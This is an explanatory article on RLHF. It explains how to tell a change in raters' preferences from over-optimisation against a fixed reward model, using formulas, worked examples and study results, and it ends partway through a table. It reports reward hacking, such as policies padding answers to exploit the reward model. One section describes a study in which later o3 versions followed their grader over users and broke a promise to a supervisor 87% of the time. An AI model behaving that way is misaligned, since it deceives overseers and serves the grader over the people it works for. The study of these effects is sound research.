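# Distinguishing a moving reward target from a fixed but misspecified reward proxy

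## What are the target and the proxy in preference-based training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training language models on human raters' judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities such as helpfulness and tone, which people can recognise but nobody can write down as a formula. They first train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which outputs the raters will prefer. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

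A recurring failure in preference-based training is that raters begin to give the model's outputs lower ratings while the reward model's score is still rising. One possible cause is that the raters' preferences have changed. Another is that their preferences have not changed, but training has moved the model towards outputs that the reward model scores too highly. The two causes need different remedies and are easy to confuse, partly because "human preferences" can mean what raters want, the labels they gave, or the reward model fitted to those labels.

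### Comparing outputs

The best-known description of the procedure is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT. OpenAI reused the paper's methods for ChatGPT later that year. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these examples and used the resulting model as the starting point for all later training.

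The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in this dataset produced many labels. The labels were noisy, with any two contractors agreeing on a comparison about 73% of the time.

Preference-based training is appealing in large part because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and all the answers may be wrong.

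### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single number. To connect that number with the raters' choices, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It assumes that each output $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, and that a rater prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

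where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose a long answer has a score of 2 and a short answer to the same question a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that raters will choose the long answer 73 times in 100. With equal scores the prediction would be 50 in 100, and with a difference of 3 it would be 95.

The developers know the choices but not the scores, so they fit the reward model by adjusting the network until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted the choices of contractors whose labels it was trained on about 72% of the time, and those of contractors whose labels it had never seen about 70% of the time. That is close to the rate at which the contractors agreed with one another.

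The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. If the raters become stricter and every answer's score drops by three points, the long answer scores −1 and the short one −2, but the difference is still 1 and the raters still choose the long answer 73 times in 100. Developers therefore cannot detect a general rise in strictness from comparisons, however many they collect. Ouyang and colleagues also asked their contractors to grade each output from 1 to 7, and absolute ratings like these would fall if the graders became stricter. Lambert describes the usual practice as training on rankings and keeping ratings, where they exist, as extra information about the data.

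*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) gives the general result that two reward functions predict exactly the same preferences if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Raters could therefore become harsher about medical questions and more lenient about poems without changing their comparisons. The paper also shows that two such reward functions lead to the same best model under the usual training objective, so a fall in ratings that comes purely from this kind of strictness is no reason to change the model.

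The result does not hold for every kind of strictness. If raters become harsher about long answers in particular, the gap between long and short narrows or reverses, and new comparisons will show this. They will also show a change in how strongly raters prefer one answer to the other. If the gap in the example doubled from 1 to 2, the order of the two answers would stay the same, but the long one would win 88 times in 100 instead of 73.

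### Training against the score

In the last step the developers train the language model itself. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is now the policy, $\pi$: for each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output. The policy produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Taken alone this would reward any output with a high score, including strange ones quite unlike anything the raters had ever compared. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The quantity they maximise, on average over prompts, is

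$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term contains the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The penalty is zero when the two models behave identically, and it becomes large when the new model often produces outputs that the old one hardly ever produced. The number $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026. Its main purpose, as Rafailov and colleagues explain, is to keep the new model's outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is accurate only for similar outputs.

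The objective has an exact solution. The best policy's probability for each output is the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model wrote the long and short answers from before equally often. With $\beta = 0.5$, the best policy writes the long answer 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.33. With the weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, it writes the long answer more than 99.99% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.69, even though raters chose the short answer about a quarter of the time. Because the KL divergence grows as the policy shifts towards high-reward outputs, researchers use it to measure how strongly a policy has been optimised against its reward model. With enough optimisation, outputs can get worse as their scores rise, which is called over-optimisation.

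### Three things that can move

The target, $r^*$, is what the raters would prefer on reflection. A rater working quickly may pick an answer that looks thorough and regret the choice after reading the answer properly. In that case, the label already differs from the target at the time of the rating. In other papers, $r^*$ can mean the hidden reward that generates the raters' labels (Rafailov and colleagues) or what the developers actually want (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*).

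Most of the theory treats the target as fixed. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) let the reward change over time, writing it as $r(x,a,t)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the output and $t$ is the time at which a rater judged it. They point out that ordinary training methods cannot represent a change in preferences, so if raters favoured one output last year and the other this year, these methods treat the disagreement as noise in the labels. Preference change in this strict sense means that raters switch which output they prefer while the prompt and both outputs stay the same.

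The proxy is the reward that training maximises. It is usually a reward model fitted to labels from some past period, and it stays fixed until somebody replaces it. Wang and colleagues call a proxy misspecified if it ranks outputs differently from the target. Comparisons don't determine the score's zero point, so a proxy can be right or wrong about the order of outputs and the gaps between their scores, but not about the overall level. Ouyang and colleagues chose a level by setting the average score of the contractors' own answers to zero.

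The policy is the model being trained. It changes at every training step, while the target and the proxy may both stay fixed. In some methods, the policy and the proxy are not fully separate. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to the labels without a separate reward model. The proxy is then only implicit, in the ratio of the policy's probabilities to those of the starting model. It is still distinct from the target, because the labels come from particular people at a particular time.

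### The assistant with the long answers

Suppose that in the spring, raters usually chose an assistant's longer answers. The developers fitted a reward model to those choices, and it gave longer answers higher scores. They then trained the assistant to score well on it. By autumn, the answers are very long and the reward model's score is higher than ever, but the raters are giving the assistant lower grades.

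In one version of the story, the raters have tired of long answers. They preferred them in the spring, but given the same two answers today, they would choose the short one. The reward model was a fair record of their preferences when the developers fitted it, but it is now out of date.

In the other version, the raters wanted detail all along, not length, and in the spring the longer answers happened to contain more of it. A comparison records which answer won but not why, so a reward model that favoured length fitted the labels about as well as one that favoured detail. Padding was then an easier way to get a high score than adding detail, and the assistant learned to pad its answers. The raters would have disliked padded answers in the spring too, if they had seen any.

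A single problem can have more than one cause. When OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was often too verbose and blamed this both on trainers who preferred longer answers because they looked more comprehensive and on over-optimisation. The first is a fault in the labels and the second comes from optimising too hard against a reward model, but neither involves a change in preferences.

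Some experimental evidence supports the second version. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model make answers to everyday questions wordier without changing their substance. Three people judged each pair of answers, as did a set of reward models and chat models. The models preferred the wordier answer about 60% of the time, and their choices often differed from the human majority's. The researchers ran the same test on four other surface features, including jargon and vagueness. Across all five, the strength of the feature correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

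That is good evidence about padding but weaker evidence about length in general. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often favour more detailed answers, which are naturally longer, and leaves open whether human preference is ever wholly independent of length. A reward model that gave no credit for length might therefore be wrong in the other direction. Judgements from a single occasion, however careful, also cannot show whether the judges would have answered differently a year earlier.

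### When developers move the proxy

The developers of the long-winded assistant may change its reward before they find out which version is true. They can fit a new reward model to new labels. Ouyang and colleagues describe the comparison and training steps as a cycle that developers can repeat, with each new policy supplying outputs for the next round of comparisons. Developers can also edit the existing reward by hand, for instance by subtracting points for length.

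Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tried the second option on a small Llama model. They subtracted either four or eight points from the reward for every 100 tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions, though its accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the researchers ran the same training without the penalty, so the penalty was responsible. It changed the proxy but not anyone's preferences, and training on the changed proxy had effects the researchers had not intended.

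After a deliberate change of this kind, new scores also can't be compared with earlier ones. Scores from the edited and original rewards are on different scales, and two separately fitted reward models need not share a zero point, so a rise in score is meaningful only if the same reward model produced both scores.

When ratings of a model's outputs fall while the reward model's score rises, the policy has changed, because training changes it. The developers also know whether the proxy has changed, because they know when they refitted or edited it. It is harder to tell whether the target has changed, because nobody observes it directly, and lower ratings may come from a change in taste, worse outputs, or both.

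## How does harder optimisation against a fixed proxy cause drift?

Ratings can fall even when neither the target nor the proxy changes, because training changes the outputs. Training moves the policy away from the outputs that raters compared and selects new ones by their score. Some of these score highly because raters would like them and others because the reward model overestimates them, but the training signal doesn't distinguish between the two. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

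### How rare errors become common

This example returns to the assistant with the long answers, using invented numbers. Before training, the assistant writes plain answers 90% of the time, detailed answers 9% and padded answers 1%. Their target scores are 0, 3 and −1, respectively. The reward model scores plain and detailed answers correctly but gives padded answers a 4 because it counts padding as detail.

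This reward model would do very well on fresh comparisons. If raters judged random pairs of the starting model's answers, only about 2 pairs in 100 would set a padded answer against one of another kind, and the reward model would be wrong only on those. But the best policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a weaker penalty makes padded answers common:

| Penalty weight β | KL divergence | Detailed answers | Padded answers | Average proxy score | Average target score |
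|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 9% | 1% | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 56% | 17% | 2.34 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 54% | 44% | 3.40 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 14% | 86% | 3.86 | −0.43 |

With β = 1, training mostly replaces plain answers with detailed ones, and both scores rise. By β = 0.5, almost no plain answers are left, so the proxy score can rise further only if padded answers replace detailed ones, and the target score is already falling. At β = 0.25, the assistant is worse than it was before training.

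The reward model now ranks the assistant's answers poorly, even though it hasn't changed. At β = 0.5, about half of all random pairs of answers would contain exactly one padded answer, and the reward model would rank all of those pairs wrongly.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) generalises this argument by splitting the reward into two parts, $r = \alpha q + (1-\alpha)s$, where $q$ is the output's actual acceptability and $s$ is a spurious feature that the preference data happened to reward. The whole reward is in the exponent, so a smaller β favours outputs with high $s$ more strongly, as well as those with high $q$. Whether outputs get better or worse then depends on how $q$ and $s$ are correlated among the outputs the model can produce. In the example, they are positively correlated until the plain answers run out.

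### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers had often seen this effect in practice, but measuring it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by using a reward model in place of people. Their "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers set aside a tenth of these labels for validation and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

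The gold model was a frozen network, so the way it scored outputs could not change during the experiment. Any fall in the gold score had to come from the optimisation.

The researchers optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The policy itself stays the same, and a larger n means more optimisation pressure. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores closely followed

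$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that the researchers fitted separately for each method and reward model. Both formulas set the starting policy's score to zero. The first term is the early improvement, and the second is the damage, which grows faster than the improvement.

Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ in the best-of-n formula. The gold score is 0.9 at $d = 1$, peaks at 2.5 when $d = 5$, and falls back to zero at $d = 10$. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than unselected ones. A $d$ of 5 is a KL divergence of 25. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of only $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so it would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach 25. The researchers went up to 60,000 answers, a KL divergence of about 10. They had chosen the formula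 when they had data only up to 1,000 answers, so its good fit at 60,000 confirmed a prediction.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks about 37% of the way to the point where the gain returns to zero, compared with halfway for best-of-n, and then declines more gradually. Reinforcement learning also requires far more KL divergence to get the same improvement, so KL divergence is a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods.

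The proxy score rose throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$ at high KL divergence. A developer watching only that score would have got no warning of the peak.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to one proxy was a sponge, which the gold model also scored well. The best of 100 was a confused sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score nearly four times the sponge's but a negative gold score. But the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

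Gao and colleagues also varied model size and the amount of data. Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More labels helped too, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Training the proxy on four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not improve it. Policy size made surprisingly little difference, though they compared only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

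The experiment's main weakness is that it uses a gold reward model in place of people. The gold and proxy models had the same architecture and may have shared some errors, which would make over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold labels also had no noise. The experiment leaves out any gap between the labels people give and what they want, which Gao and colleagues describe as a further source of over-optimisation.

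Wang and colleagues later reported the same pattern across model sizes and alignment methods, including direct preference optimisation. *Better Call Reward* (2026) found it in legal reasoning, where the researchers could check answers for correctness. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 examples was 43 percentage points lower than before training. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

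Accuracy does not depend on taste in legal prose, so a change in preferences cannot explain this fall. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01 at step 45, so a small KL divergence does not rule out over-optimisation.

### Why the target score falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the reward model is enough to make training disappointing, but not to make it harmful. Suppose the proxy score is the target score plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of proxy score then brings, on average,

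$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target}) + \operatorname{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of target score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real and half is luck. The target score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never turns down.

The target score can fall only if the errors depend on the kind of output. Gao and colleagues think the main cause of the fall in their experiments was that optimisation took the outputs outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that had learned to favour length would keep rewarding it even where longer answers were no better. They had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT setup, where optimised policies wrote very long answers to prompts that called for short ones.

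Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain the turning point geometrically. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies together form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy scores higher the further it lies in that direction. The proxy and the target are two such directions with some angle between them.

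Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the target is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the target score at first. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the solid and cannot go further that way, because some action already has a frequency of zero. The proxy score can still rise if the policy moves along the face, but this new direction may lower the target score.

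In the example of the assistant, the solid is a triangle whose corners are all-plain, all-detailed and all-padded answers. Starting from the original mix and climbing the proxy score by the steepest route, the policy gives up plain answers for a mixture of the other two, and the target score rises from 0.26 to 0.39. At that point no plain answers remain. The policy has reached an edge of the triangle, and the only way to a higher proxy score is along that edge towards all-padded answers, where the target score is −1. (The route differs from the one in the table because the KL penalty measures distance differently.)

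A policy may hit several faces before it reaches the proxy's maximum, and the target score can start falling at each change of direction. The risk is smaller when the angle between proxy and target is small. Karwowski and colleagues tested many pairs of proxy and target in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees. The target score dropped in 19.3% of about 30,000 cases, so optimising a flawed proxy does not always lower the target score. That percentage depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often language models over-optimise.

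They also derived a rule for stopping training before the target reward falls. The rule requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the target. It stops training when the proxy score rises too little, for the distance the policy moves, to guarantee that the target is still rising. In their tests, the rule prevented every fall. But because it guards against the worst target consistent with the limit, it often stopped too early, losing between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Developers of a language model would first have to estimate the angle, which requires an independent way of judging outputs.

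### How much a KL penalty helps

The KL penalty is the usual safeguard, but in the experiments of Gao and colleagues it worked no better than stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, which widened the gap between them. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

In theory, how well the penalty works depends on how the reward model's errors are distributed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the target score plus an error. If the error is independent of the target score and both have light tails, meaning that extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, the best policy's target score keeps rising as the penalty weakens, without limit if the target itself has no upper limit.

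When the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, extreme errors are rare but still common enough for a policy to exploit. The policy can occasionally produce an output with an enormous error and otherwise behave like the starting model. This raises its average proxy score a lot and hardly changes its KL divergence, but its target score need not improve at all.

When proxy errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average proxy score with very little KL divergence. For example, suppose errors above 1,000 occur in one output in a billion, and the policy raises that to one in a hundred. This adds at least 10 points to the average proxy score, with a KL divergence of about 0.15. If errors above a million occur once in $10^{18}$ outputs, the policy can gain the same 10 points by producing them once in 100,000, with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003. These probabilities follow a power law, which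 is heavy-tailed. With an exponential distribution, where the chance of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, each change would require a KL divergence of about 10.

Kwa and colleagues examined which kind of tail real reward models have by scoring random strings of tokens with two open models, and text from a chat model with the larger one. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13, for a gain of a few hundredths of a point.

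Light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are probably not independent, because the outputs that a reward model overestimates most may also be ones that people dislike. The invented assistant has errors of this kind. They are light-tailed, since they are never larger than 5, but they all occur on padded answers.

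Independence is also hard to replace with a weaker condition. Requiring the errors to average zero at every level of quality, for instance, isn't enough. If the reward model is accurate about very good and very bad answers but erratic about middling ones, the highest scores will go to middling answers that it happens to overrate.

A light-tailed reward distribution may not stay light-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes an experiment in which searching for exploitable token sequences gave the rewards heavier tails. Under a KL penalty, the gold score rose sharply and then collapsed. Under a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a related measure that is more sensitive to large increases in an output's probability, it usually rose and then levelled off. The Rényi penalty made training more stable but did not correct the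 reward model's errors.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same objection to KL penalties in general, that they limit the damage a bad proxy can do but don't repair the proxy. It also notes that some large training runs now use no KL penalty, and its examples are runs that train models to reason, one of them with rule-based rewards. A rule that checks a final answer is harder to exploit than a model of human preferences, but the legal case above shows that a reward for reasoning can be a poor proxy too.

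### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues found that more labels delayed over-optimisation but could not find a neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the target scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of at most $K$ from its starting point, the average gain in target score is at most

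$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Each term in the brackets limits the gain separately. A small $K$ limits it because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot pick out the best answers very often. The labels limit it because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers and carry no information about any others. Even someone who read the labels perfectly could at best choose the best relevant answer among those $2M$, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly with more draws.

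Only the smaller limit matters. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, extra optimisation can still raise the proxy score, but there is no reason, based on the labels, to expect a better target score. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\log(pM)$, so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 more KL divergence.

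They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling could reach, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for one based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, increasing $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the gain by only about 40%.

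The evidence for very slow growth is strong, but the exact formula is less certain. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\log M$ fitted almost as well as the square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiments used a gold model instead of people, and they selected or reweighted answers from a fixed policy instead of training one. The formula is also an upper limit on the gain, so it explains why improvement must stop but not why the score then falls, which depends on where the reward model's errors are.

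### Models that learn to follow the grader

In all of this work, the policy exploits errors in the reward without representing the reward process. A more capable model might work out what its grader rewards and act on that directly. Gao and colleagues did not expect their models to be able to do this, and they warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI looked for this behaviour in OpenAI's o3. A model that does what its users want and a model that does what its grader rewards behave identically when users and grader favour the same thing. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewarded one style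 of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then tends to write code in the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is following the grader.

The team applied this test to four versions of o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions had a stronger tendency to follow the grader over each of three alternatives: users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these alternatives against each other, the results changed much less over training, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to documents about preferences in general.

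A second test measured honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could not complete its task without it. When the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, the late version broke its promise 87% of the time. When they described a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished, it did so 9% of the time. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's rate was already close to 87% without any documents, so the documents mainly made it honest when they described a grader that rewarded honesty.

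The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), shows that the trend was clear in two of the four main coding evaluations and weaker or uncertain in the other two. The researchers considered other explanations, including that later versions might absorb the documents better, and found none that could account for the trend. They also tested a different model before and after it was trained to cheat on its rewards. Its tendency to follow the grader on one feature of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

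This is good evidence that longer training can make a model more sensitive to what its grader rewards, at least in coding. It does not measure over-optimisation, since the researchers did not track a target score over the run, and o3's grader was not a reward model fitted to raters' preferences. It still bears on the fixed-proxy account, because a policy that follows its grader will find where the grader's scores depart from the raters' preferences more reliably than one that finds these places by trial and error. Such a policy could do so without the gradual decline shown in the curves.

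### What a fixed proxy predicts

If over-optimisation is the cause of falling ratings, the damage should depend on the amount of optimisation, not on how much time has passed. If one team runs 10,000 training steps in a week and another spreads the same steps over a year, both using the same reward model, their policies should end up giving equally bad answers. Two policies from the same week should differ a great deal if one was trained lightly and the other heavily. In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues without a KL penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the step count is a rough measure of the damage.

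The decline should also stop when training stops. A frozen policy keeps giving the same mix of answers to the same prompts, and with a fixed target those answers are worth as much as before. If the developers go back to a checkpoint from before the peak, its earlier ratings should return. However, best-of-n sampling applies pressure without any training, so developers who raise n after release are still optimising. Average ratings can also fall if users start to send kinds of prompts that the policy handles badly, even though neither the policy nor anyone's preferences have changed.

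A better reward model should delay the decline. In the illustrative best-of-n curve, lowering $b$ from 0.1 to 0.08 moves the peak from $d = 5$ to $d = 6.25$ and raises it from 2.5 to just over 3.1. A larger reward model has this kind of effect, and so do more labels, though their returns diminish quickly. If the target is fixed, the extra labels do not have to be recent, because comparisons that raters made two years ago are as useful as comparisons of the same outputs made today.

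## How much do raters' preferences change over time?

If raters' preferences change, old labels gradually stop matching what people want, and a policy's ratings can fall without further training. The speed of preference change is hard to measure because labels also change for other reasons.

### Five reasons why labels change

Suppose raters chose the longer of two answers in 70% of comparisons in the spring but only 55% in the autumn. They may have changed their minds about long answers, but four other explanations also fit these figures.

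The developers may have hired different people. If beginners choose the longer answer 80% of the time and experts 40% of the time, reducing the share of beginners from 75% to 37.5% would produce exactly this fall, even if no individual rater changed. The prompts may also have changed. If raters prefer long answers to open-ended questions and short answers to factual ones, sending them more factual questions would lower the rate. The instructions may have changed too, for example to tell raters to mark down padding. Or the raters may have become less consistent. If they started answering three-quarters of the comparisons at random, the rate would also fall to 55%, though random answers alone could never push it below 50%.

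Only a change of mind is preference change in the strict sense. Some of the other changes can still move the target that a developer cares about:

| What changed | Does the developer's target move? |
|---|---|
| Raters' minds | Yes |
| The pool of raters | Only if the people the model serves have changed too |
| The instructions | Only if the developers now want something different |
| The prompts | Not for any single prompt, but some kinds of answer now matter more to the average |
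| The consistency of the answers | No |

Developers can check their own records for changes in the rater pool, the prompts and the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Those two sets of labels would differ even if no contractor's preferences changed. It is harder to tell whether a rater has changed their mind or is answering inconsistently, because in both cases the same person gives a different answer to the same question.

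### How often people repeat their own choices

Retest agreement is how often a rater makes the same choice when shown the same comparison again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured it for pairs of chatbot answers to questions from participants' own ChatGPT histories. In each pair, one answer drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Ten of the participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. Agreement was 74% where they had originally called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

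These figures could occur without any change in preferences, and three days is a short time for tastes to change. If a rater always has an 80% chance of choosing answer A over answer B, they will choose A twice 64% of the time and B twice 4% of the time, which gives a retest agreement of exactly 68%. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of about 1.4. A wider gap produces more agreement, which fits the difference between the "much better" and "slightly better" comparisons. However, the sample is small enough that sampling error alone would allow a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 78%, and ten people may not be typical.

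For comparison, *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) gives earlier figures of 73% to 77% for agreement between different raters on text summaries and 63% on labels of helpfulness and harmlessness. The tasks differ, but people seem to agree with their own earlier judgments about as often as they agree with one another.

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, measured how often raters agreed with themselves and with each other. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase "rather than" in research papers as annoying or legitimate. When they saw the same items again in a disguised form, one repeated the original label 76% of the time and the other 84%. They agreed with each other on 74% of items, but mainly about which uses were acceptable. One found 91 uses annoying and the other 66, with only 19 in common. Replacing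 one rater with the other would therefore change most of the list of annoying uses.

Some inconsistency appears even with no delay between judgments. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people talked to four chatbots at once, then rated the conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The highest-rated chatbot came first in the ranking only 68.8% of the time.

Numerical scores can be even less stable. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to score research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Most of the ideas came from an AI system, but each researcher scored one human-written idea in both rounds. The intraclass correlation between the two scores for that idea was 0.59, where 1 would mean everyone repeated their score exactly. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points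 on the 10-point scale to be distinguishable from noise.

The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01. Zhang and colleagues call this drift, though the data are also compatible with no change in the average. They also found no significant change in how much weight the researchers gave to originality, clarity and the other criteria.

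They also used the first round of scores to tune an AI evaluator, which then chose the ideas for the second round. Those ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first set, but the difference fell to −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45, after they subtracted the change in each researcher's score for the repeated idea. The interval is too wide to rule out a real gain of 0.29, so the study is better evidence of unreliable scores than of moving standards.

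People answer some questions more consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, and later rated some of the same pairs in reverse order. No repeat rating differed from the first by more than one point. Judging similarity may be easier than deciding which answer is better.

If raters' preferences are changing, a model trained on their old answers should become steadily less accurate, whereas if they are merely inconsistent, it should predict next month's answers as well as next week's. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tested this by training models on people's answers from earlier sessions and tracking the errors on later questions. For some participants, the errors grew over time in three of four settings, although one of the tests fell just short of statistical significance. This is modest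 evidence that some people's preferences really changed.

### What lies behind inconsistent ratings

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain individual cases of inconsistency using PRISM, a dataset from 2023 in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. It identifies 683 pairs of ratings in which one person judged nearly the same prompt and answer twice. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings were at least 15 points apart.

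They then kept only the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. This left 44 cases, with an average gap of 35 points, which they sorted into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the rater has no real opinion | 25 | A chatbot's greeting, rated 10, 50 and 100 |
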